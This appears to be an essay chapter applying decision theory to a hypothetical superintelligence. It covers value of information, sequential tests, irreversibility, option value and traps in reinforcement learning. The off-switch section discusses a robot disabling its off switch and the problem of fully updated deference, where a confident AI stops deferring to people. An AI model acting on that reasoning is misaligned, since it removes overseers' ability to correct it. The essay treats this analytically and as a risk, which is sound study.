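The decision analyst Ronald Howard gave the standard answer in a 1966 paper called "Information Value Theory". The value of information is the difference between choosing after an observation and choosing without it:

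value of information = E[U(best action after the result)] − E[U(best action now)]

As with the value of computation, the first term averages over the results the agent might get. But this formula leaves out what the agent gives up to make the observation. The observation is worth making only if its value is higher than that loss.

*The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells an example of Howard's. A construction company is bidding for a government contract. The lowest bid wins, and no bidder can see the others' bids. How much should the company pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid?

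Suppose the work would cost the company $6 million, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be $5 million, $7 million or $9 million. A bid just under $7 million wins two times in three and earns about $1 million each time, for an average of $667,000. A bid just under $9 million wins only one time in three but earns about $3 million, for an average of $1 million, so it is the better choice. With the spy's report, the company earns nothing, $1 million or $3 million, for an average of $1.33 million, so it should pay up to $333,000 for the report. All of this value comes from the case where the rival bids $7 million, because without the report the company would bid just under $9 million and lose a contract that could have earned it $1 million.

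The same calculation applies to the contaminated water supply. The right treatment is worth 100, the wrong one −200, and shutting off the supply 40. The two contaminants are equally likely. Suppose that the mind can test the water first and that each test is equally accurate for both contaminants.

| Test | Credence in the contaminant it indicates | Best action | Expected utility | Value of the test |
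|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Shut off | 40 | |
| 75% accurate | 75% | Shut off | 40 | 0 |
| 90% accurate | 90% | Treat | 70 | 30 |
| Perfect | 100% | Treat | 100 | 60 |

Decision analysts call the last figure the value of perfect information or, as the UBC Wiki notes, the value of clairvoyance. No real test of the water can be worth more than 60.

A single 75% test is informative but worthless, because neither result would change what the mind does. Treating is better than shutting off the supply only at a credence above 80%, and one test can raise the mind's credence only to 75%. Two independent 75% tests together are worth 18.75, because they agree 62.5% of the time, and when they do, the mind's credence rises to 90%.

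A test's value depends on more than its accuracy. A test might identify the contaminant with certainty half the time and otherwise give no reading. Guessing whenever there was no reading would bring its overall accuracy to 75%, the same as the worthless test. But this test is worth 30, because the mind knows when it has an answer and can shut off the supply when it doesn't.

If the perfect test takes an hour, testing first is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 60 in value. How long the hour feels to the mind doesn't change this calculation unless the mind dislikes waiting or the wait keeps it from other work.

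A quicker test can be better than a more accurate one. Suppose the 90% test takes ten minutes. If delay does less than 0.6 units of harm per minute, the mind should use the perfect test. Between 0.6 and 3 units per minute, it should use the quick one, and above 3 it should shut off the supply without testing. The mind may also be able to reduce the harm from delay by shutting off the supply while the test runs, so that the town goes without tap water for an hour rather than risk drinking poison.

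### Free evidence

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957, which applies even when a test uses no time or resources. Suppose someone wants to bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything else the bettor knows. On the theory Ayer was criticising, both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence. Ayer asked why, in that case, it would be better to base the bet on the second.

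I. J. Good replied in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that an agent who maximises expected utility can never expect to lose by making a free observation before choosing. Write P(k) for the probability of result k, and EU(A | k) for the expected utility of act A given that result. Then

choosing now = max over A of Σ P(k) · EU(A | k)

looking first = Σ P(k) · [max over A of EU(A | k)]

Let A* be the best act without looking. After any result k, the best act is at least as good as A*, because A* is still available. Weighting this comparison by P(k) and summing over all k gives the theorem. Looking first is strictly better unless one act would be best after every possible result.

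The 90% test of the water shows how this works:

| Action | If the test indicates X | If the test indicates Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for X | 70 | −170 | −50 |
| Treat for Y | −170 | 70 | −50 |
| Shut off the supply | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Without the test, the mind has to choose one row, and the best average is 40. The test lets it choose the best entry in each column, so it gets 70 either way.

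Others reached this result before Good. Torsell notes that L. J. Savage published a proof in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey had written one in a note that stayed unpublished until long after his death in 1930. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument in 1931. She also showed that if a bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies over a series of bets, the bettor's actual winnings, not just the expected ones, will be at least as large with more evidence as with less.

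In a single case, though, free evidence can lead to a worse result. One time in ten, the 90% test indicates the wrong contaminant. The mind then poisons the town further, for a result of −200. Without the test, it would have shut off the supply, for a result of 40.

The theorem applies only when the observation takes no time that matters, doesn't change what any of the acts would lead to, and leaves the same acts available afterwards. The agent must also expect to update its credences properly and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Good's proof uses a single set of probabilities, so it doesn't directly cover a mind that uses a range of them.

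Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives cases where it is rational to refuse free information. In the simplest, someone would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only if she doesn't know who the villain is. If she reads a plot summary before choosing, she will choose the biography and enjoy herself less. One of Schwarz's readers replies that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. On that description, the summary removes one of her options, so the theorem doesn't apply.

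Another of Schwarz's cases is harder to explain away. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick if you had nothing to go on, and has put $1 in that box. Someone now offers you a free note that names the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident it is right. If you don't read it, you will pick the box the psychologist expected and get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. This assumes causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Such cases are rare for people but might be less rare for a mind whose choices others could predict by running a copy of it. Information can also be harmful when rivals respond to what an agent knows.

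Most ordinary cases don't involve spoilers or predictors. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) also extends the theorem to observations that shift the agent's credences without making it certain of what it observed, such as a glimpse of something in poor light.

Good also applied his theorem to evidence an agent already has on file, since he counted consulting a record as an observation. This supports one part of the argument from speed. A mind that could read everything ever published on plant disease in a fraction of a second should do so before it does anything about the wheat. The theorem doesn't imply that it should also wait two days for a leaf, because the theorem assumes that getting the evidence has no downside, and a two-day delay does.

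### When to stop testing

Tests often come in a series, and the agent can decide after each one whether to run another. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a method for this in the 1940s. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes the method. The investigator first decides what risk of each kind of mistake is acceptable, then keeps collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to meet that standard.

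Suppose the mind has a cheap sensor that takes one reading of the water per minute, and that each reading is right 60% of the time. A reading that indicates X multiplies the odds in favour of X by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a reading that indicates Y divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on how far one contaminant is ahead:

odds = 1.5ᵈ

where d is the lead. At a lead of 12 the odds are about 130 to 1, which is a credence of just over 99%.

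Each reading adds one to the lead 60% of the time and subtracts one 40% of the time, so the lead grows by 0.2 per reading on average. Reaching a lead of 12 takes about 59 readings on average, including the few runs in which the wrong contaminant gets there first. At one reading a minute, that takes about an hour, however fast the mind thinks. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would experience that wait as about 112 years.

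Stopping at a lead saves many readings. If the mind instead took a number of readings fixed in advance and went with the majority, it would need about 140 to be equally accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average than one of Wald's type. So if the sensor can do nothing else, no intelligence can reach the same accuracy with fewer readings on average.

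The mind also has to decide how sure to be. Suppose each minute of delay costs 1:

| Lead at which it stops | Confidence | Average number of readings | Expected utility before delay | Expected utility after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 13 | 51 | 37 |
| 7 | 94% | 31 | 83 | 52 |
| 12 | 99% | 59 | 98 | 39 |

A lead of 7 is best. Stopping at 4 and holding out for 99% are both worse than shutting off the supply at once, which is worth 40. If delay lost only a hundredth as much value, the mind should wait for a lead greater than 12. The right amount of evidence depends on how much value is lost as time passes in the outside world, and thinking faster doesn't change it.

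A mind that wants an answer sooner needs more sensors or better ones. Twelve sensors with independent errors would deliver 59 readings in about five minutes. If there is a 5% chance that the manufacturer wired every sensor backwards, no number of readings can raise the mind's credence above 95%. To become more confident, it would have to test a sensor on water whose contents it already knew.

### Thought in place of experiments

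*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) argues that a better thinker would still need most tests. Without experiments, prototypes and failures, Kelly writes, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results". In Kelly's view, no AI could produce working fusion in a day by thinking about all past experiments on nuclear fission, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

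Kelly also considers whether simulations could replace experiments. A simulation can run faster than what it represents only by leaving something out, and people have to check what it leaves out against the real thing, which runs at its own pace. A simulation that included every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. Kelly doesn't deny that AI would speed up science considerably, and expects it to ask questions no human would ask.

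In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways a fast mind could use more thinking to spend less time on tests. It could find the answer in old data, devise a faster test, or build equipment that does the experiments faster. It could run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests into one whose results are hard to interpret. It could also skip the tests and build something that works whichever of its best guesses is true.

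Programmers can test a change quickly and easily, so they try things constantly and fix what breaks. A failed space probe can set engineers back years, so they think for a long time before the launch and fit general-purpose instruments that they can use for experiments nobody has thought of yet. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, almost every physical test would be like launching a space probe. If it has to wait 5,500 subjective years for a leaf to arrive, it is worth spending a few of those years deciding which leaf to ask for.

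Which of these methods would work depends on the question.

**Old data** are enough only if the possible answers predict different things about observations that somebody has already made. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an earlier version of Kelly's essay, gives examples of people overlooking what was in front of them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through one until the seventeenth century. Although these examples show that people can miss things for a very long time, the ancients would still have had to experiment to find out, for instance, which fabrics leak.

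*Think Twice* also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They could do this with so little data because they already knew what Napoleon looked like and only had to pick out his face from those they remembered.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity. They write that it took eight years to test the theory on new data, in the solar eclipse of 1919, and that the wait did not delay any real progress because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. But Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. Eight years before the eclipse he had only an early version, which predicted half the correct bending of starlight. A mind that trusted that version without a test would have been wrong. Still, the Mercury data were available the whole time, and a fast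 mind could have checked each version against them in moments.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that a civilisation with satellites could have tested general relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks. A clock in a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day relative to a clock on the ground, which atomic clocks can easily detect. But someone has to build and launch the satellite first. A faster test helps only if the equipment already exists or can be built in less time than the slow test would take.

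Sometimes the question is about the slow process itself. If people want to know whether a drug is safe to take for twenty years, a two-week test on cells helps only to the extent that cells in a dish predict what happens in patients, and establishing that requires following patients for years. Kelly's argument is strong here. *Think Twice* suggests a way round the problem for ageing. Repairing damage to the body as it builds up might not require a full understanding of how cells age, so the necessary experiments could be fewer and simpler. That is possible, but nobody can confirm it by thinking alone.

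Suppose a superintelligence has 1,023 candidate fungicides, at most one of which works, and each trial takes two days. Running the trials one after another would take more than five and a half years, but running them all at once in separate dishes would take two days.

With some thought, ten dishes are enough. You can number the fungicides from 1 to 1,023 and write each number as ten binary digits. Each fungicide goes in the first dish if its first digit is 1, in the second dish if its second digit is 1, and so on. After two days, you write 1 for each dish in which the fungus died and 0 for each in which it survived. The ten digits are the number of the fungicide that works, or all zeros if none does. This works only if the fungicides don't interfere with one another. If several might work, the results would be much harder to interpret, but a fast mind could do the extra thinking.

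*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. This sort of saving isn't possible when each step depends on the last. If breeding resistant wheat takes six generations of ten weeks each, it will take over a year whether the higher intelligence has one field or ten thousand.

Simulations leave things out, as Kelly says, but this is often harmless. A weather model ignores almost everything about individual air molecules and still gives a useful forecast for tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AIs that learned to control robots partly or entirely in simulation. Those simulators work because people measured the relevant mechanics long ago. Nobody has measured how the new fungus behaves in a field, so a simulation of it would rely on the mind's own guesses.

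**Designs that work either way.** According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This was cheap, and it meant nobody had to settle the theory before the launch. In the water supply example, suppose the town could install a filter that removes both contaminants, an option worth 90. A perfect test would then be worth only 10 instead of 60, and if an hour's delay would lose more than 10, the mind should order the filter without testing. Without the filter, the only option that is safe either way is to shut off the supply, so a test could gain much more.

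The new tools are the most ambitious items on the list. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that an AI could direct experiments inside it without waiting for laboratory staff. As with Yudkowsky's molecular machines, the AI would have to design the bacterium using what it already knew, and if the first version failed, the AI would have to wait for a laboratory again.

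Neither side has shown how many experiments a superintelligence would need. Kelly's examples are problems that people haven't solved, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of data and how much from failing to draw the right conclusions from existing data. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the number of experiments needed depends on who chooses them. In the wheat example, thinking could cut years of trials to two days, but not to one second.

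### Asking someone first

A mind can also learn by asking people. If it is supposed to act for them and isn't sure what they want, their answers are evidence about how good its plan is.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but isn't certain what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

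Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the human knows whether the plan is good, she allows it when it is and stops it when it isn't, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Her decision works like a perfect test, and its value is the difference, 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the close parallel with the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

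"The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot overseen by a perfectly rational human never does better by disabling its off switch. If the robot thinks its plan might be good or might be bad, it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision depends on the plan's value. The robot would gain nothing from leaving itself exposed to lightning that might switch it off, if the chance of a strike were unrelated to whether the plan was good.

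The person's slowness matters to a fast mind only because of what is lost during the delay. If she takes ten minutes to answer, waiting is still worthwhile as long as the delay lowers the value of the outcome by less than 6.

However, people are not perfect judges. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely and the toddler has little idea what to do if something goes wrong.

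How good does the judge have to be? Suppose she is right with the same probability whether the plan is good or bad. The answer depends on how sure the robot already is:

| Robot's credence that the plan is good | Worth of acting at once | Worth of asking a perfect judge | Accuracy a judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 54% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98% |

Almost any honest judge is worth asking at 70% confidence, but at 99% even a perfect judge adds only 0.2, and a short delay could lose more than that.

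Human mistakes are also not equally likely in every case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, by letting her allow a plan of value U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β at 10, she allows the good plan 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Asking her is worth about 4.4 at a credence of 70%, still well above 1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to robots with any beliefs and humans who are irrational in any way, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

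Even a perfectly rational person can judge badly if she lacks the relevant facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers situations in which neither the human nor the AI sees everything. If the mind has spent the equivalent of a century on a plan for the wheat valley, it might not be able to explain the plan in the ten minutes someone has to consider it. She might then judge the plan by how familiar it looks, and so stop a good one or allow a bad one.

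Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that designers can keep a robot willing to ask by making it less sure of itself, but only up to a point. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies has more reason to ask, but it also gets worse at proposing plans, and the loss is greater when it has more plans to choose from.

A more serious objection is that a superintelligence might have better ways to learn than asking. In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might have reason to disable its off switch, collect the information and then decide for itself. A fast mind could read everything the people in the valley had ever written and predict what they would say. If that made it 99% sure of their answer, it would expect to learn almost nothing by asking. The website Arbital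 calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the mind has learned everything it expects to learn from people, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer to them.

That calculation is only as good as the mind's model of what people want. If the mind had never considered that the farmers might value an old variety of wheat for reasons they hadn't written down, it could be 99% sure that they would accept burning the valley and still be wrong. A person with an off switch could have corrected it in ten minutes, but the mind would have calculated that her answer was worth no more than 0.2.

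## Actions that cannot be undone

If the mind burned the valley and the farmers then explained why they had kept the old variety, it would learn of its mistake too late to fix it. If it had only closed the roads, it could reopen them. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take enough resources or cause enough harm to affect the choice. In decision theory, irreversibility matters only if the agent may still learn something, though people often treat it as a reason for caution in its own right.

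An agent that will never learn anything more will never have a reason to change course, so it loses nothing by giving up the ability to do so. It should take the action with the highest expected utility, even if that action is permanent. Similarly, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says that in cost-benefit analysis, uncertainty and irreversibility together change the rule for choosing only when there is also an opportunity to gather new information.

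### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by the economist Claude Henry from the same year examine choices such as whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will later value it. They show that the prospect of learning more gives a decision-maker an extra reason to hold off, even one who doesn't mind risk. Environmental economists call the extra value of not committing yet "quasi-option value". According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), these results cover all-or-nothing choices and choices where the benefits rise in proportion to the size of the investment.

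*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a short proof for the all-or-nothing case. Committing today is worth the same however much the agent later learns, because it can't act on what it learns. Keeping the choice open is worth at least as much with better information as with worse. Expecting to learn more can therefore change the best choice from committing to waiting, but never from waiting to committing.

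The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck have a well-known example with numbers, which the lecture slides *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets* work through. A firm can build a factory for 1,600. The factory makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal chances, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so an income of 200 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 200/0.1 = 2,000 today. Therefore

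build now = −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600

By the usual rule, the firm should build, since it expects to gain. But it could also wait a year and build only if the price rises:

wait = ½ × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/0.1) = ½ × (−1,455 + 3,000) ≈ 773

Waiting is worth about 173 more than building now. The slides also show that the option to build the factory this year or next for 1,980 would be worth as much to the firm as a now-or-never chance to build it for 1,600.

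Changing one assumption at a time shows that waiting is better only when the firm both expects news and can't undo its choice:

| | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price known next year, no resale | 600 | 773 |
| Price still unknown next year, no resale | 600 | 545 |
| Price known next year, resale at full cost | 827 | 773 |

In the second row, the firm would have to decide next year without knowing the new price, so waiting would lose it a year's income and gain it nothing. In the third, it could build now and sell the factory for 1,600 if the price fell, so it does not need to wait to learn the new price.

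Pindyck (2005) describes the lost option as a cost of investing, as real as the cost of a machine. Building the factory now costs 2,373 (1,600 in money plus an option worth 773) and brings in income worth 2,200.

### Only bad news counts

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, expresses the choice as a rule. The agent should commit now only if

cost of delay > chance that news will reveal a mistake × size of the mistake

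Delaying the factory by a year loses 200 in income but saves 145 in interest on the building cost, so it costs about 55. There is an even chance that the price will fall, in which case building the factory would lose about 455. Waiting therefore avoids an expected loss of about 227, far more than the 55 it costs, so the firm should wait.

This rule doesn't depend on how good the good news might be. If the higher price were 500 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,600, but waiting would be worth about 1,773, so the firm would still gain 173 by waiting. If the lower price were 150 instead of 100, the firm would want the factory at either price and should build it at once. The economist Yishay Maoz calls this the "Bad News Principle". Bernanke notes that it doesn't depend on disliking risk, and that an investment can have an arbitrarily large expected profit and still be worth deferring.

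A superintelligence might therefore be convinced that its plan would do enormous good and still have reason to hold back. A large benefit is a reason to hurry only to the extent that delay would lose some of it. In the factory example, delay loses only the first year's income of 200, however high the price goes afterwards. A plan that would save a thousand lives a day is different, because every day of delay loses a thousand lives.

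The value of waiting also depends on how much the agent already knows. Bernanke pictures an investor's beliefs as an urn of black and white marbles. The share of white marbles is the investor's probability of good results. Each good result adds a white marble and each bad one adds a black marble. With two white marbles out of four, one good result raises the probability from 50% to 60%. With 200 out of 400, it raises the probability to only 50.1%. The more marbles the urn holds, the less the next result can change the probability, and the more reason the investor has to commit now.

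A mind that had read and understood everything ever published would already have a great deal of evidence on most questions. It would seldom gain much by waiting for one more observation, which favours acting quickly. But it might have almost no evidence about a fungus that nobody had seen before.

The factory example also shows the difference between two measures of the benefit of waiting that economists often confuse. Quasi-option value, here about 227, is the value of learning to an agent that has already decided to wait (Traeger 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). Dixit and Pindyck's option value, here the 173, is net of what the agent gives up by not committing.

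### When learning more favours boldness

Epstein's short proof covers only a choice between committing completely and not at all. Many irreversible choices are a matter of degree, and for these Epstein found that expecting to learn more doesn't always favour caution.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can turn some farmland into highways now and more later, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The more the planner expects to learn before the second decision, the less land it should pave now. The prospect of learning matters only if some of the possible findings might make the planner want to pave more and others might make it wish it had paved less.

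Another example is someone who spreads her savings over three years. Her spending in the first year is irreversible. In the second year she can invest what she hasn't spent, at an uncertain return. If she will know more about the return by then, two opposing effects determine whether she should spend less in the first year. Money she has kept is more useful if she will know what to do with it. But better information will also make her later years better on average, so she has less need to save for them.

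Which effect is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra spending loses its value to her as she spends more. Here is a worked case in which her savings earn nothing in the first year, and her investment in the second is equally likely to quadruple or to shrink to a tenth:

| Relative risk aversion | Share saved in the first year if she will learn nothing | Share saved if she will know the return before investing |
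|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 75.8% |

With a value above 1, she should spend slightly more in the first year because she expects to know more later. A mind rationing a country's grain reserve could reason the same way. If it expected to learn next year which wheat resisted the fungus, it might release more grain this year, even though the grain can't be recovered once people eat it.

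Economists disagree about how common such cases are. Narain and colleagues argue that the prospect of learning favours flexibility much more widely than Epstein's examples suggest, and that the real exceptions are "somewhat special and probably not empirically important". A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, reports that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to let their spending vary from year to year, which in Epstein's savings example is the same as being highly risk-averse. The effects in the table are also small. None of this applies to the all-or-nothing case, so it doesn't justify the mind burning the valley before the leaf arrives.

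### A valve that opens again

In the contaminated town, shutting off the water supply has so far been a final choice, worth 40. Suppose instead that the mind can reopen the valve at any time, and that an hour without tap water reduces the value of the outcome by 10. It can then shut off the supply at once, spend the hour on a perfect test and apply the right treatment. This plan is worth 100 − 10 = 90. If shutting off the supply cracked the pipes beyond repair, the test result would be useless and the shutoff would again be worth 40.

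The best first move here, closing the valve, is crude. A caretaker with a key could do it without knowing anything about either contaminant. A fast mind would do it early, perhaps within a millisecond, but its speed adds little, because the plan would be almost as good if the valve closed a minute later. The mind can be wrong about the contaminant at that stage, as long as it is right that it can reopen the valve and that closing it for an hour does little harm.

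That second condition can fail for some people even when it holds for everyone else. An hour-long water outage, for example, may permanently harm a patient halfway through dialysis. Before calling a step reversible, a superintelligence would need to check who could suffer permanent harm before it was reversed.

### Doing nothing can be permanent too

When waiting could cause permanent harm, acting now keeps the choice open. If the fungus leaves the valley while the mind is waiting for a leaf, nobody can bring it back. Similarly, a government can lift limits on pollution that turns out to be harmless, but it may be unable to restore an ecosystem that pollution has destroyed.

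Often both acting and waiting risk permanent losses, so the mind has to compare them. Suppose burning the valley loses 100, and the mind thinks there is a 20% chance that the fungus is dangerous. If a dangerous fungus escapes, it does a further 1,000 of damage. The leaf will arrive in two days, and if it shows that the fungus is dangerous, the mind will burn the valley then.

| Plan | Chance that a dangerous fungus escapes first | Expected loss |
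|---|---|---|
| Burn now | 0% | 100 |
| Wait for the leaf | 10% | 40 |
| Wait for the leaf | 60% | 140 |
| Close the roads, then wait for the leaf | 15% | 55 |

The mind should wait if the fungus spreads slowly, but if it spreads quickly and the mind can do nothing to slow it, the mind should burn the valley, even though leaving the valley standing would probably do no harm. The last row assumes that the fungus spreads quickly, mostly on boots and vehicles, and that closing the roads costs 5 and cuts the chance of escape from 60% to 15%. Closing the roads is then better than burning the valley or simply waiting.

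Some people argue from option value for a much broader rule, that the world should generally delay large changes because they are hard to reverse. The obvious objection is that this rule would have counted against the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress. Defenders can answer that a gamble may have been unwise even if it turned out well, and that people at the time had good reason to be careful.

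I think the objection is stronger than this answer allows, because delay has option value only if useful information arrives in the meantime. If people in 1760 had put off building factories for twenty years, they would have learned very little about what factories do to a society, and they would have lost twenty years of whatever benefits the factories brought. But the objection counts only against a rule that ignores what there is to learn, so the case for waiting two days for the leaf is as strong as before.

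### Trying it small

When an agent can get the missing information only by acting, it may be able to act on a small scale first, as when the mind treated one town on a guess to learn how to treat the other nine. If a single town's water is in a hundred separate tanks, treating one tank on a guess and using the result to treat the rest is worth 98.5, ignoring the delay, compared with −50 for treating all the tanks on the same guess.

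*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) formally models such trials for a firm considering adopting AI while AI keeps improving. The firm can install a full system now, at a cost it can't recover. It can wait a period, see how good AI has become and then decide. Or it can run a pilot, which earns nothing directly but makes the firm better at using AI, and decide afterwards. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the firm learns from it exceeds its cost.

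Installing a full system now has a further disadvantage. The system may be able to use only part of the later progress in AI, because replacing its parts would mean paying for much of the work again. Tewari calculates the value of each choice for some illustrative numbers, with the quality of today's AI set to 1:

| Expected quality of AI next period | Share of the progress that an early system can use | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
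|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

The firm should run a pilot in the first case and install the full system in the second, where it can use most later improvements. Faster progress can strengthen the case for a pilot. From the first row to the third, installing now becomes slightly profitable, but the pilot's lead over it grows from about 0.2 to about 0.7. More uncertainty about future progress, with the same average, also makes piloting and waiting more valuable without changing the value of installing now.

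The model is simpler than most real decisions. It has only two periods, it leaves out how rivals would respond, and the firm knows in advance exactly how much it will learn from the pilot. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, hasn't tested the model on data from real companies. The main gap for this question is that the pilot makes the firm more capable but doesn't show whether the technology works or is safe. A mind that was unsure whether a treatment would poison people would need a trial to find out.

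The model also assumes that the loss from a pilot can never exceed its cost. That is reasonable for a few months' trial of office software, or for a trial on one tank of water if nobody drinks from it. But if the mind released an insect that ate the fungus, it could not confine the trial to one field, because the insects would breed and fly away.

### Traps

Some mistakes also take away the chance to do better later. A trap is a state, or a group of states, from which an agent can't get back to the rest of its environment. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine what happens without that assumption.

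An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in every environment that a computer program could produce, it eventually does about as well as possible from the situation it is then in. A weaker version, which the agent BayesExp meets, requires this only on average over time. An agent can meet either version by falling into a trap, but the standard is still demanding because it applies to every computable environment.

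Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, an agent that meets this standard will with probability 1 either make the event happen or reach a point after which it has no real chance of making it happen. The event could be the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer get itself destroyed.

The proof depends on showing that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has opened a certain kind of sealed vial ten times, gained nothing and decided never to open another. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which opening an eleventh vial would bring perfect rewards for ever. An agent that stops at ten never does well in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. It has to open the eleventh vial, and then the same argument applies to the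 twelfth. If each vial has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n of them is at most

0.99ⁿ

That is 37% for a hundred vials and about 0.004% for a thousand.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to nearly perfect rewards for ever. However, the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had already designed would be destroyed even without this assumption. The theorem also does not specify when the agent will be destroyed, which could be a very long time away.

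"Incapacitated" is arguably too strong a word, because it would also apply to an agent that had made itself perfectly safe and could still do everything else it wanted. Cohen and colleagues reply that in the real world, an agent that can't destroy itself has usually lost much of its ability to act. They point out that psychiatric hospitals know even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

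The most questionable assumption is that the agent should try to do well in every computable environment. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, though it would be more sensible to accept a small chance of missing something wonderful.

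An agent that maximises expected utility can permanently give up on an action that might have paid more. In a simplified case from the paper, an agent can always take a safe action that pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never pay anything. The agent cares about each step 10% less than the one before. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% confident that the action will never pay. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should give up, and it will never find out if the action would have paid later. Cohen and colleagues think that giving up is reasonable, given what happens to agents that never give up.

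Thinking faster doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already covers agents with unlimited time to think before each action. The risk depends on how many dangerous things the agent tries, and a fast mind might try them sooner. With a 1% risk per vial, an agent that opened one vial a month would have a 30% chance of surviving for ten years, while an agent that opened one a minute would have the same chance of surviving for two hours.

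Thinking faster helps when an agent can resolve its uncertainty about a danger by reasoning from what it already knows. A child who could work out the forces on a falling body wouldn't need to jump to learn whether he could fly. But if the agent needs new information, as with a vial of unknown contents, it can only open the vial, leave it shut or find a safer way to test what is inside.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it did better than both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

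The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger to protect Mentee. People may avoid a deadly sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar. But Mentee may miss good actions that the mentor would never try, and it is safe only if the mentor is. If the mentor were human, even an agent that thought a million times faster would have to learn from the mentor at human speed.

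## Delay, rivals and the moment to act

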